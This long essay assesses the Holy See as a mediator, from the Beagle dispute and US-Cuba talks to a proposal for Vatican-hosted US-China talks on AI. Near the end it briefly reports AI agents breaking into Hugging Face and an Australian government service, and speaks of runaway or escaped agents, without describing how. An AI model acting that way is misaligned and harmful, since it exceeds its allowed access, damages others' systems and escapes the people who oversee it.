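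The breakthrough came from Argentine politics. Defeat by Britain in the 1982 Falklands War discredited the junta, and Raúl Alfonsín, who had campaigned on ending the dispute with Chile, became president in December 1983. By then, two diplomats meeting at The Hague had sketched a simpler bargain in which Argentina gave up the islands and Chile accepted a narrow strip of sea around them. The two countries signed a treaty on roughly those lines in November 1984, and were still at peace when Muzas wrote about the case in *A Bottle of Wisdom, a Barrel of Prudence* (2023).

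Every negotiator Laudy interviewed believed that Argentina and Chile would have gone to war in 1978 without the Vatican. That is unusually strong evidence that a mediator made a difference, though they were all participants looking back years later. But the Vatican could not make Argentina accept a settlement. In Zartman's terms, both governments were ready in 1978 to avoid a war but not to give up their claims.

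The case also complicates the choice between neutrality and leverage, since Laudy says the pope had both. He had no stake in the islands and a large following in both countries. The Church sponsored peace rallies and special masses, and Samoré scolded the leaders in the press. The United States had far more power than the Vatican but little influence over either government, because it had criticised both for human rights abuses and stopped selling them arms.

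### The United States and Cuba, 2014

American and Cuban officials had been negotiating secretly for about a year when Pope Francis wrote to Presidents Barack Obama and Raúl Castro in the summer of 2014. He urged them to resolve the cases of prisoners on both sides, including Alan Gross, an American contractor whom Cuba had arrested in 2009, and to restore normal diplomatic relations, which the two countries had lacked for more than half a century.

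The Vatican did not design the agreement, and Altheide (2018) says in *Vatican Mediation and the Venezuelan Crisis* that its role fell short of formal mediation. But Obama's adviser Ben Rhodes, one of the American negotiators, called that role indispensable because the two governments, which did not trust each other, could state their promises in front of the Vatican. "Nobody could go back on something that they told the Pope," he said. If one side broke its word, the Vatican could say so publicly.

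On 17 December 2014 Cuba released Gross, and the two presidents announced that they would restore relations. Embassies reopened the next summer. But the American trade embargo remained, and in 2017 Trump tightened the rules on travel and business again. The people who made a promise before the pope may have kept it to avoid embarrassment, but it did not bind Obama's successor.

Rhodes had a reason to praise the Vatican, because its support made the policy easier to defend at home. The talks had also begun well before the pope's letters. It seems fair to credit the Vatican with helping two already willing governments finish a deal.

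### The Cuban missile crisis, 1962

Digital Watch's *The Vatican's peace test* lists the Cuban missile crisis among the Holy See's past successes. On 25 October 1962, while American ships were blockading Cuba to stop Soviet missile deliveries, Pope John XXIII appealed on the radio for governments to listen to humanity's cry for peace and to negotiate, without blaming either side. The Soviet newspaper Pravda printed the appeal prominently the next day. On 28 October, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles.

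There are good reasons to doubt that the appeal caused the withdrawal. Soviet records used by the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali in *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997) show Khrushchev telling colleagues on the 25th that he was prepared to remove the missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. Kennedy made that promise and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, and the pope negotiated neither concession.

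The appeal may still have helped Khrushchev present a retreat as an act of peace. He later spoke warmly of it to Norman Cousins, an American editor who carried messages between Moscow, Washington and the Vatican. But by then he was trying to improve relations with the Church, so his praise is weak evidence of what influenced him in October.

### Venezuela, 2016

In Venezuela the Vatican tried to mediate between the government and the opposition, who disagreed about who should hold power. The opposition had won control of the legislature in December 2015 and wanted a referendum on removing President Nicolás Maduro. Altheide describes how Maduro's government obstructed the vote, jailed opposition leaders and kept journalists out of the country. In October 2016, days after the authorities suspended the referendum, Maduro visited Pope Francis. Talks opened at the end of the month with a Vatican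 envoy and several former heads of government.

In early December the Vatican's secretary of state, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, wrote to the participants. He asked for food and medicine to enter the country, a timetable for elections, the return of the legislature's powers and the release of political prisoners. The letter soon became public, and a leader of the ruling party attacked it. The opposition refused to continue because the government had not kept its promises. Crux (2017) reported two months later that the talks were frozen but that the Vatican had not given up.

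Maduro had little reason to settle, since a fair referendum could have ended his presidency. The talks also relieved some of the pressure on him, because the opposition had called off a march on the presidential palace to give the talks a chance. Zartman warns that a party may negotiate only to gain time or satisfy outsiders. A mediator can make such talks look respectable without getting anything in return.

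### Pope Leo's offer on Ukraine, 2025

In May 2025, after speaking with Putin, Trump suggested that Russia and Ukraine hold peace talks at the Vatican. Pope Leo XIV, elected that month, was willing to host. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said it would be inelegant for two mainly Orthodox countries to discuss their conflict on Catholic ground. The two countries' delegations met in Istanbul instead.

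Leo had also called Russia's war an "imperialist invasion" in 2022, while he was a bishop in Peru. Religion Watch's *Vatican seeking new diplomatic role under Leo XIV* (2025) summarises an article by the church historian Massimo Faggioli. He thinks states accept Catholic organisations as peacemakers, but don't accept the Holy See itself as a real mediator between countries at war. He cites the Community of Sant'Egidio, a lay Catholic group that helped end Mozambique's civil war in 1992. Faggioli expects the Holy See to struggle most when a war also divides churches or religions.

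In an interview published that September, Leo said that acting as a mediator was much less realistic than speaking up for peace. The Holy See has had more success in this war with a smaller task. Since 2023 its envoy, Cardinal Matteo Zuppi, has helped pass lists of prisoners and missing children between Kyiv and Moscow. Both governments can gain from getting people home without agreeing on the border.

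### The scientists' statements on nuclear war

The Pontifical Academy of Sciences advises the pope and has members of many faiths and none. In October 1981 it brought fourteen specialists to the Vatican to describe what nuclear weapons would do to people. Their statement, attached to *Letter of His Holiness John Paul II to H.E. Ismat T. Kittani* (John Paul II, 1981), concentrated on medicine. It cited an official estimate that a one-megaton bomb on a city of two million would kill 250,000 people and severely injure another 500,000. A city with 18,000 hospital beds might have 5,000 left, enough for one injured person in a hundred.

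The pope sent scientists to present the findings to the leaders of the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union. Physics Today reported that President Ronald Reagan gave the scientists about 15 minutes, did not ask them to sit down and told them the United States had to negotiate from strength. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, was more cordial.

A larger meeting followed in September 1982. According to Crisis Magazine's *Statement by Religious Leaders* (1983), presidents or representatives of 36 national academies issued a declaration against nuclear war, and scientists from the American and Soviet academies went to Vienna together to explain it to religious leaders. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Declaration on Prevention of Nuclear War* (1982) called on states never to use nuclear weapons first. Scientists from both blocs thus endorsed a rule that Brezhnev had pledged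 in June to follow but that Washington rejected. NATO kept the option of using nuclear weapons first against a Soviet invasion.

The declaration also said there was no prospect of a defence good enough to protect cities. Six months later Reagan announced a programme to make nuclear missiles obsolete by shooting them down. Bateman (2019) recounts in *The Vatican's Nuclear Diplomacy from the Cold War to the Present* that the Academy began a report on the programme in 1985. The Americans lobbied against publishing it, while the Soviet foreign minister urged the pope to condemn the programme. John Paul II did not argue for either side, but he made sure the report never appeared.

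The meetings succeeded in bringing together scientists from hostile blocs, who agreed on a text and kept talking, much as they did at Pugwash. The Academy could choose a question that doctors and physicists could answer, and nobody had to speak for a government. There is little sign that the statements changed American or Soviet policy. The unpublished report also shows how a host can lose some freedom to speak when both governments care what it says.

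### Comparing the cases

The table shows how each attempt fared on four conditions that might help a Vatican effort succeed. It leaves out the Academy, whose guests were not negotiating for their governments.

| Case | Both accept the Church's standing | Both want a way out | The issue is narrow | Secrecy holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle: avoiding war, 1978–79 | Yes | Yes, from war | Yes | Mostly |
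| Beagle: stalled talks, 1979–83 | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly |
| Beagle: settlement, 1984 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| US–Cuba, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missile crisis, 1962 | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No, the appeal was public |
| Venezuela, 2016 | Partly | No | No | No |
| Russia–Ukraine, 2025 | No | Doubtful | No | No, the offer was public |

The most useful comparison is between two periods of the Beagle talks, since the parties and the islands stayed the same. The talks stalled while the junta ruled Argentina and succeeded within a year of its fall, which supports Zartman's view that the wish to settle matters most. The comparison is still imperfect, because Samoré had died in 1983 and in the last year the delegations mostly negotiated directly instead of through the Vatican.

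Narrowing a dispute helps only if it leaves the two sides something to trade. The British arbitration decided a narrow legal question, and Argentina, which lost, rejected the ruling. The Vatican's mediators could treat the islands and the surrounding sea separately, so Chile got the islands and Argentina got most of the sea. Secrecy seems helpful but not essential, since the talks survived the leak of the pope's proposal.

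These cases cannot show which conditions are necessary. Four yes-or-no conditions allow 16 combinations, and the record covers only a few of them. Venezuela and Ukraine each lacked several conditions, so nobody can tell which missing condition caused the failure. Anyone filling in the table already knows the outcome of each case, and may be too quick to conclude that the parties wanted peace wherever peace followed. There may also be failed attempts that the Vatican has kept secret.

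The two clearest successes also involved Latin American countries where the Church had followers and long experience. Argentina and Chile were overwhelmingly Catholic, and Cuba's government had worked with the local archbishop to free political prisoners in 2010. None of the cases shows the Holy See settling a dispute in which one government had little reason to care what Catholics thought.

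## The proposal that the Holy See bring Washington and Beijing together on AI

In 2025, when official talks between the United States and China had lapsed, Joanna Wiaterek, who writes about AI governance, published a plan for Vatican mediation. Wiaterek noted that no international body was mediating between the two countries on AI, and suggested that Pope Leo XIV and the Pontifical Academy of Sciences do so. The two governments have since agreed on their own dialogue. The Holy See does not seem to have offered to mediate on AI, and neither government is known to have asked it to.

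### Three scenarios

Wiaterek describes three things the Vatican could do, and is open about what each would probably fail to achieve.

| What the Vatican would do | What should come of it | Limits Wiaterek gives |
|---|---|---|
| Invite American and Chinese scientists to a study day or week on the risks of frontier AI | A joint report on how each side sees the dangers | Little influence on policy, and no contact afterwards |
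| Host a forum for scientists from both countries, perhaps every six months | A regular exchange of forecasts and safety concerns | Participants must keep coming when relations are tense, and governments and companies may ignore the results |
| Have the pope receive officials from both countries for negotiations | A binding agreement to de-escalate the AI race | The Vatican cannot enforce anything, companies make many of the decisions, and the governments may not come |

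The Academy would need only a venue and suitable participants for the study week and the forum. The papal talks could require much more, depending on whether Leo just hosted the officials or made proposals of his own. To mediate, his staff would have to understand what each side could trade, such as chip licences for limits on training.

Wiaterek thinks people might dismiss papal talks as idealistic unless the scientists had met first. Starting with the scientists is sensible, though a report by scientists is still far from a binding treaty. The Academy's nuclear meetings in the early 1980s produced a text that scientists from both blocs supported, but it had little visible effect on either government.

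The case for papal talks depends on four claims: the Vatican has no stake in the AI race, it has the authority and knowledge to help, both governments would come, and talks there could achieve something direct talks cannot. The study week would only require a few dozen scientists to be free to attend.

### Whether the Vatican is neutral

The Holy See doesn't sell chips or AI models and has no military ambitions. Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, has advised the Vatican on AI. In the National Catholic Register's *Can Pope Leo Help Stop the ‘AI Arms Race’?*, he says the Church might be the only institution that can lead the moral discussion, because no other religion is both big enough and centrally organised.

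American companies have had good access to the Vatican. Representatives of Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic visited Rome in the months before Leo published his letter on AI in May 2026, according to Antena 3's *Lobby la Sfântul Scaun*, which relays reporting by Politico. On 29 April, a group that included people from Google, Meta and Amazon met Leo briefly and then spent hours with the Vatican's head of communications. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended the letter's launch. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, belongs to the Pontifical Academy of Sciences.

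The companies don't appear to have got what they wanted, since Leo called for strong regulation and told developers to put the common good before profit. Still, a Chinese official could reasonably ask whether the Vatican hears as much from engineers in China as from those in the United States.

The Future of Life Institute, which co-hosted a Vatican meeting on AI in October 2026, also organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause and the later Statement on Superintelligence. American officials who reject any slowdown would hardly regard it as a neutral host.

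Leo is an American citizen, and he voted by post in the November 2026 midterm elections, according to O Dia's *'Máquinas são ferramentas, não pessoas', diz papa Leão XIV* (2026). Beijing might worry that he favours the United States, but some Americans accuse him of favouring China. Peter Thiel, the investor who helped finance JD Vance's 2022 Senate campaign, said in June that Leo was "working for the Chinese Communists", according to *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons* in Letters from Leo, a newsletter that supports the pope. There is no good evidence for the accusation, but it suggests how Leo's opponents would attack a deal he brokered.

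The most serious difficulty is that Leo has taken a position on a question that divides the two governments. In October he said the most urgent need was for "effective international institutions", with shared standards and independent oversight. Chinese officials have long asked for a larger role for the United Nations, while Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Leo did not endorse China's proposals, but Trump's officials would have reason to expect him to favour the kind of institution they have refused to join.

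### What the encyclical asks for

Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica humanitas*, his first encyclical (a letter setting out Catholic teaching), on 15 May 2026 and published it ten days later. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), the signing date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 letter on the condition of workers during the Industrial Revolution.

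Leo's speech to AI researchers on 30 October, which the Vatican published as *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), is a useful guide to the letter because he cited its numbered paragraphs for each point:

- The future of AI depends on human choices, so people have a duty to guide it, change it and sometimes reject particular uses (paragraphs 97 and 104).
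- AI must be "disarmed" (110).
- Decisions about life, freedom and the use of force need human control that is effective, informed and responsible (198–200).
- Everyone should have access to the benefits, especially people in the greatest need (71–72 and 161).
- The world needs international institutions that can protect the common good (64), and people harmed by AI need a way to hold someone responsible (105 and 107).

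Leo's standard for the use of force is stricter than anything Trump and Xi are known to have agreed to. Bessent said only that humans would be involved, without saying they must be well informed. Leo could usefully press both governments on this point, because their existing pledges do not settle it.

He is less clearly an ally of people who want a pause. In October he warned against treating AI as merely a race to win, and said that a reliable system was worth more than a very powerful one that people could not adequately predict or control. He does not ask for a halt to training in any of his five points. In July a Vatican diplomat told a UN meeting that the need for "robust governance" did not mean placing limits on AI, according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat calls for ‘robust governance’ of AI*. If the Holy See did mediate, its first proposals would therefore more likely concern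 weapons, accountability and fair access than a cap on compute.

### The Vatican's meetings on AI

In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, whose first signatories included Microsoft and IBM. In May 2026 Leo created a commission to coordinate AI work across Vatican offices. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, Leo writes in his encyclical that the Church does not claim to offer a final opinion on many specific questions and encourages honest debate among experts.

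Two meetings in 2026 came closest to what Wiaterek proposed. From 14 to 16 July, more than 200 Nobel laureates, academics and others met in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo to discuss AI and nuclear war, according to *Pope's encyclical sparks Vatican summit on AI, nuclear disarmament* (Adibuah, 2026). Cardinal Silvano Tomasi told them they had come to show that dialogue was still possible, according to *Nobel Laureates convene at Castel Gandolfo to address AI and nuclear threats* (Sunday Examiner, 2026). *War and AI* (Salesian Bulletin, 2026) reports that the programme included speeches and closed sessions, and ended with a "Rome Declaration" on peace in the age of AI. It is unclear whether any of the guests came from China.

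The October meeting was smaller and more technical. The Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute brought researchers together with the Vatican's AI commission at the Casina Pio IV, a villa in the Vatican gardens. Notre Dame Law School's *Notre Dame Faculty Contribute to Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence at the Vatican* describes an earlier two-day conference the academies held there, at which 50 experts discussed AI, peace and social justice.

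Cardinal Michael Czerny, who chairs the commission, told the researchers he wanted to move from words and ideas to possible policies and actions. "Who should do what?" he asked, according to Vatican News' *IA, llamamiento a favor de las normas y la responsabilidad humana*. Stuart Russell urged developers to stop trying to build machines more capable than people. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan theologian and one of the moderators, said researchers were now asking for binding rules and institutions that can verify them.

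*Report from the Vatican* (Marcus 2026) describes a small private session followed by the papal audience. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for doubting that current methods will lead to human-level AI, told the group he agreed with Russell that the present path was "untenable". So Czerny's commission heard the same warning from people who disagree about how capable AI will soon become.

The scientists Vatican News and Marcus named all work in North America: Russell at Berkeley, Marcus at New York University, Max Tegmark at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Valérie Pisano at the Montreal institute Mila. Neither account mentions anyone from a Chinese institution. That is a poor start for a forum between the two countries, though the organisers could easily have found Chinese guests through Russell, who helped found the IDAIS meetings with scientists from Tsinghua. They may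 have invited no one from China because they wanted to advise the commission rather than start a US-China dialogue.

The Vatican can attract well-known scientists and learn from them. It has not shown that it could judge a dispute about whether a data centre was secretly training a model, but it could ask scientists from both countries to advise it. Its moral authority will depend on whether the two governments care what the pope thinks.

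### Whether Washington would come

The best quotation for supporters of the idea comes from Vance, who is Catholic. He told the New York Times in Rome in May 2025 that guiding the world on AI was among the most "profound and positive" things Leo could do. He said the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" on the changes AI would bring, but he thought the Church was. A year later, after Leo published the encyclical, Vance called it "profound".

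Vance was asking for moral guidance, though, which does not require a government to negotiate or concede anything. Brian Burch, the American ambassador to the Holy See, made a similar distinction. On 5 May 2026 he welcomed the Vatican's views on regulating AI, but would not say whether Washington would sign a Vatican-brokered agreement. The answer was "in the details", he told reporters, according to National Catholic Register's *US ‘Welcomes’ Vatican Input on AI Regulation, Says Ambassador Burch*. He described the Holy See's comments on AI as "largely pastoral", and said America's role was to make the country safer, stronger and more prosperous.

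Trump has been much less polite. After Leo called for peace during the war in Iran and criticised the administration's treatment of immigrants, Trump called him "weak" on crime and "terrible" on foreign policy. Leo replied that he was not afraid of the president. Burch denied there was a rift, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio was about to visit the pope.

In 2025, before this quarrel, Trump suggested the Vatican as a place for Russia and Ukraine to talk, so he doesn't object to meetings there in principle. He might accept one again if he thought it would produce a deal he could announce. But he already meets Xi directly, and in November he took credit for their "joint guardrails". He has little reason to share that credit with a pope whose judgement on foreign policy he has publicly ridiculed.

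### Whether Beijing would come

The Holy See and the People's Republic of China have no diplomatic relations. The Communist government expelled the pope's envoy in 1951, and the Vatican moved its embassy to Taiwan. The Vatican is the only state in Europe that still recognises the government in Taipei, although since 1971 it has kept a lower-ranking diplomat there instead of an ambassador. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and requires any country that wants full relations with it to break off relations with Taipei. The Vatican therefore has no embassy in Beijing through which to explore a sensitive proposal.

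The dispute over Taiwan might complicate even a meeting of scientists. Chen Chien-jen, an epidemiologist who was Taiwan's vice president and later its premier, is a member of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences. Beijing would probably insist that he stay away from any Academy meeting with Chinese scientists. If the Academy agreed, people in Washington and Taipei could accuse it of letting China choose the guests.

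The Vatican and Beijing negotiate over the appointment of bishops. From the late 1950s China's state-supervised Catholic church consecrated bishops without the pope's approval, while other Chinese Catholics worshipped in unregistered communities loyal to Rome. In September 2018 the two governments signed a provisional agreement meant to give both a say in choosing bishops. They have never published the text, but the Vatican says the pope makes the final decision. They renewed the agreement for two years in 2020 and again in 2022, then for four years in October 2024.

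Beijing has not always waited for that decision. In April 2023 Chinese authorities moved a bishop, Shen Bin, to Shanghai without the Vatican's consent. Pope Francis approved the appointment three months later, while his officials complained about how China had handled it. Critics say the Vatican concedes too much to Beijing. In 2020 US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo wrote that renewing the agreement would endanger the Vatican's moral authority.

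Green thinks Washington is at least willing to listen to the pope but "China is absolutely not willing". The agreement on bishops suggests this is too strong, since Beijing has negotiated with the Vatican for years and kept the results secret. But in those talks Beijing wanted more control over Catholics inside China, and only the pope could give its bishops full standing in the Church. The pope has nothing comparable to offer on AI. Xi's government wants chips and respect for China as an equal, and it can ask Washington for both directly.

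The agreement also weakens the claim that the Vatican has no stake. The Holy See wants to protect millions of Chinese Catholics, and the current agreement expires in October 2028. If Leo's diplomats had to tell Beijing it was breaking a promise on AI, they might worry about what the authorities would do to priests in China. American negotiators would probably worry about this too.

The Vatican could remove the main diplomatic obstacle by recognising Beijing instead of Taipei. That would give it an embassy in Beijing, but it would also give China a diplomatic victory over Taiwan and make Washington even less likely to accept the Vatican as a mediator.

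Scientists might find it easier to attend. In February 2017 Huang Jiefu, a former Chinese vice minister of health, spoke about organ transplants at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, over the objections of human rights campaigners, who said the invitation would help China's image. Chinese participants can therefore come to the Academy when their government sees an advantage. An invitation to discuss AI-aided crime, which China's security minister has warned about, would be more likely to succeed than one to discuss slowing AI down.

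### What talks at the Vatican could add

Messengers are most useful when governments have trouble reaching each other, and Washington and Beijing currently don't. Bessent and He Lifeng meet often, the presidents met three times in 2026, and both governments have embassies in each other's capitals. But they lack a reason to accept limits on AI and a way to verify compliance. The Vatican has no inspectors, and it cannot supply the chips that China wants or the lead that Washington wants to keep.

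Pope Leo might be useful in witnessing promises between the two governments, as the Vatican was for the United States and Cuba. A third party trusted by both could have confirmed which of Bessent's versions of the Shenzhen understanding was right. But a published text would do this better, and Beijing would have little reason to choose the Holy See, which recognises Taiwan, as a witness.

Most of the experts who spoke to the National Catholic Register soon after the encyclical saw serious obstacles. Paolo Carozza, a professor of international law at Notre Dame and co-chair of the board that reviews Meta's content decisions, said the chances of meaningful agreements on AI looked "very poor". Victor Gaetan, a specialist in Vatican diplomacy, did not expect the encyclical to lead to mediation, "certainly not this year". He saw no evidence that either country wanted to negotiate restraint, and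 thought only a disaster might force them to.

Gaetan's forecast was about restraint, and it has held up well so far. The governments agreed to talk four months after the encyclical, but they have still not agreed to slow or stop anything. They began talking two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, without a disaster and without the Vatican's involvement.

Charles Camosy, a moral theologian at the Catholic University of America, argues that the pope should call for cooperation even if it is unlikely, because the survival of humanity may be at stake. He points out that rival powers cooperated during the Cold War. That is a good reason to keep calling for cooperation, but it doesn't show that the Vatican should run the talks. Moscow and Washington negotiated their main arms treaties directly, with outsiders mostly in minor roles.

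Will Jones, who leads the Future of Life Institute's work with religious groups, cites the Church's efforts against nuclear proliferation and human cloning as precedents. On cloning, the Church helped to raise the issue but did not bring the United States and China together. The Holy See wanted a worldwide ban on all human cloning, including for medical research, but UN members could not agree on a treaty. In 2005 the General Assembly instead passed a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with the United States in favor and China against.

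The Holy See itself seems to have come closest to an offer in July, when Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, assured an AI conference in Geneva of its "presence and openness to dialogue", according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See is open to dialogue on AI, papal message emphasizes* (2026). The message does not mention the United States, China or mediation. In September, Parolin urged nations to work together on the threats from AI in a speech at the Italian parliament, according to EWTN News' *Cardinal Parolin says nations should work together to face the threats* (2026). The Holy See's caution fits the doubts about mediating that Leo expressed in 2025.

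### Who else could help

Wiaterek's goals do not depend on the Vatican, and other hosts have advantages for some of them. The goals are to give scientists places to meet, to keep contacts going if the official dialogue stops, and to hear from countries that will live with the results.

| Host | Links with both governments | What it already does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holy See | Embassy ties with the US only | Meetings of scientists and an AI commission | Recognises Taiwan, and Trump has attacked the pope |
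| Switzerland | Embassy ties with both | Hosted official AI talks in 2024 and will host an AI summit in June 2027 | A large summit is a poor place for a private bargain |
| United Nations | Both are permanent members of the Security Council | A scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI | Washington distrusts it |
| Singapore | Embassy ties with both | Meetings on AI safety that include American and Chinese researchers | The November chip rule affects it directly |

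Switzerland has the most relevant experience. It recognised the People's Republic in January 1950, and Geneva hosted both the AI talks of May 2024 and the US-China trade talks of May 2025. Swiss diplomats have also represented American interests in Iran since 1980, so Washington is used to sending difficult messages through them. In June 2027, Switzerland will host the next AI summit in the series that began at Bletchley. These summits produce broad declarations at best, and at Paris in 2025 China signed the final statement while the United States refused. But delegations from both countries will have a reason to be there, and could meet privately without announcing a special trip.

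The UN comes closest to the joint report that Wiaterek wants. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members include Americans and Chinese, is meant to summarise what researchers know about the technology's risks and benefits. A Vatican diplomat supported the panel in June, calling a rigorous assessment "an act of responsibility", according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat calls for ‘rigorous assessment’ of AI* (2026). Governments discuss policy separately in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026.

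Washington objected when the General Assembly approved the UN panel's members in February 2026, so the panel's report may have more influence on other governments than on Trump's officials. A Vatican study week would attract less suspicion because it would clearly not be a world regulator. It might be worth holding one on a narrow question that the panel would take too long to answer, such as how two countries could confirm that an escaped AI agent had stopped.

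Singapore is a good place for a smaller meeting. Xi and Taiwan's president at the time, Ma Ying-jeou, met there in 2015, and Trump met North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, there in 2018. American and Chinese researchers already attend its AI safety conferences. However, Singapore has an interest in the chip dispute, because the November rule covers exports to it.

The Vatican is particularly badly placed to keep contacts going if the official dialogue stops. The most likely cause of a break is another quarrel over Taiwan, when Beijing would be most sensitive about the Holy See's recognition of the government in Taipei. Swiss or Singaporean hosts would have an easier time, although no host can make a government answer messages it wants to ignore. They could at least keep scientists and former officials meeting until the governments were ready to talk again. IDAIS and the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue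 already do much of this.

Leo's best opportunity may be to speak for people outside the US and China. Carozza reads the encyclical as saying that everyone has a stake in AI and should have a chance to shape it. The Church has about 1.4 billion members, many in Africa, Latin America and the Philippines, and the Holy See can address governments through its mission to the UN. Beijing also claims to speak for developing countries, through its new AI organisation, but the Vatican, unlike Beijing, has no technology to sell them.

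Pope Leo could begin with the incident channel, which so far connects only Washington and Beijing. An American model has already got into an Australian government service, and the next one might reach a hospital in Manila or Nairobi. Leo could ask both governments to promise to warn any country whose systems a runaway agent has entered. Neither government would have to slow its AI development to agree. The Philippines and Kenya could make the same request through the UN.
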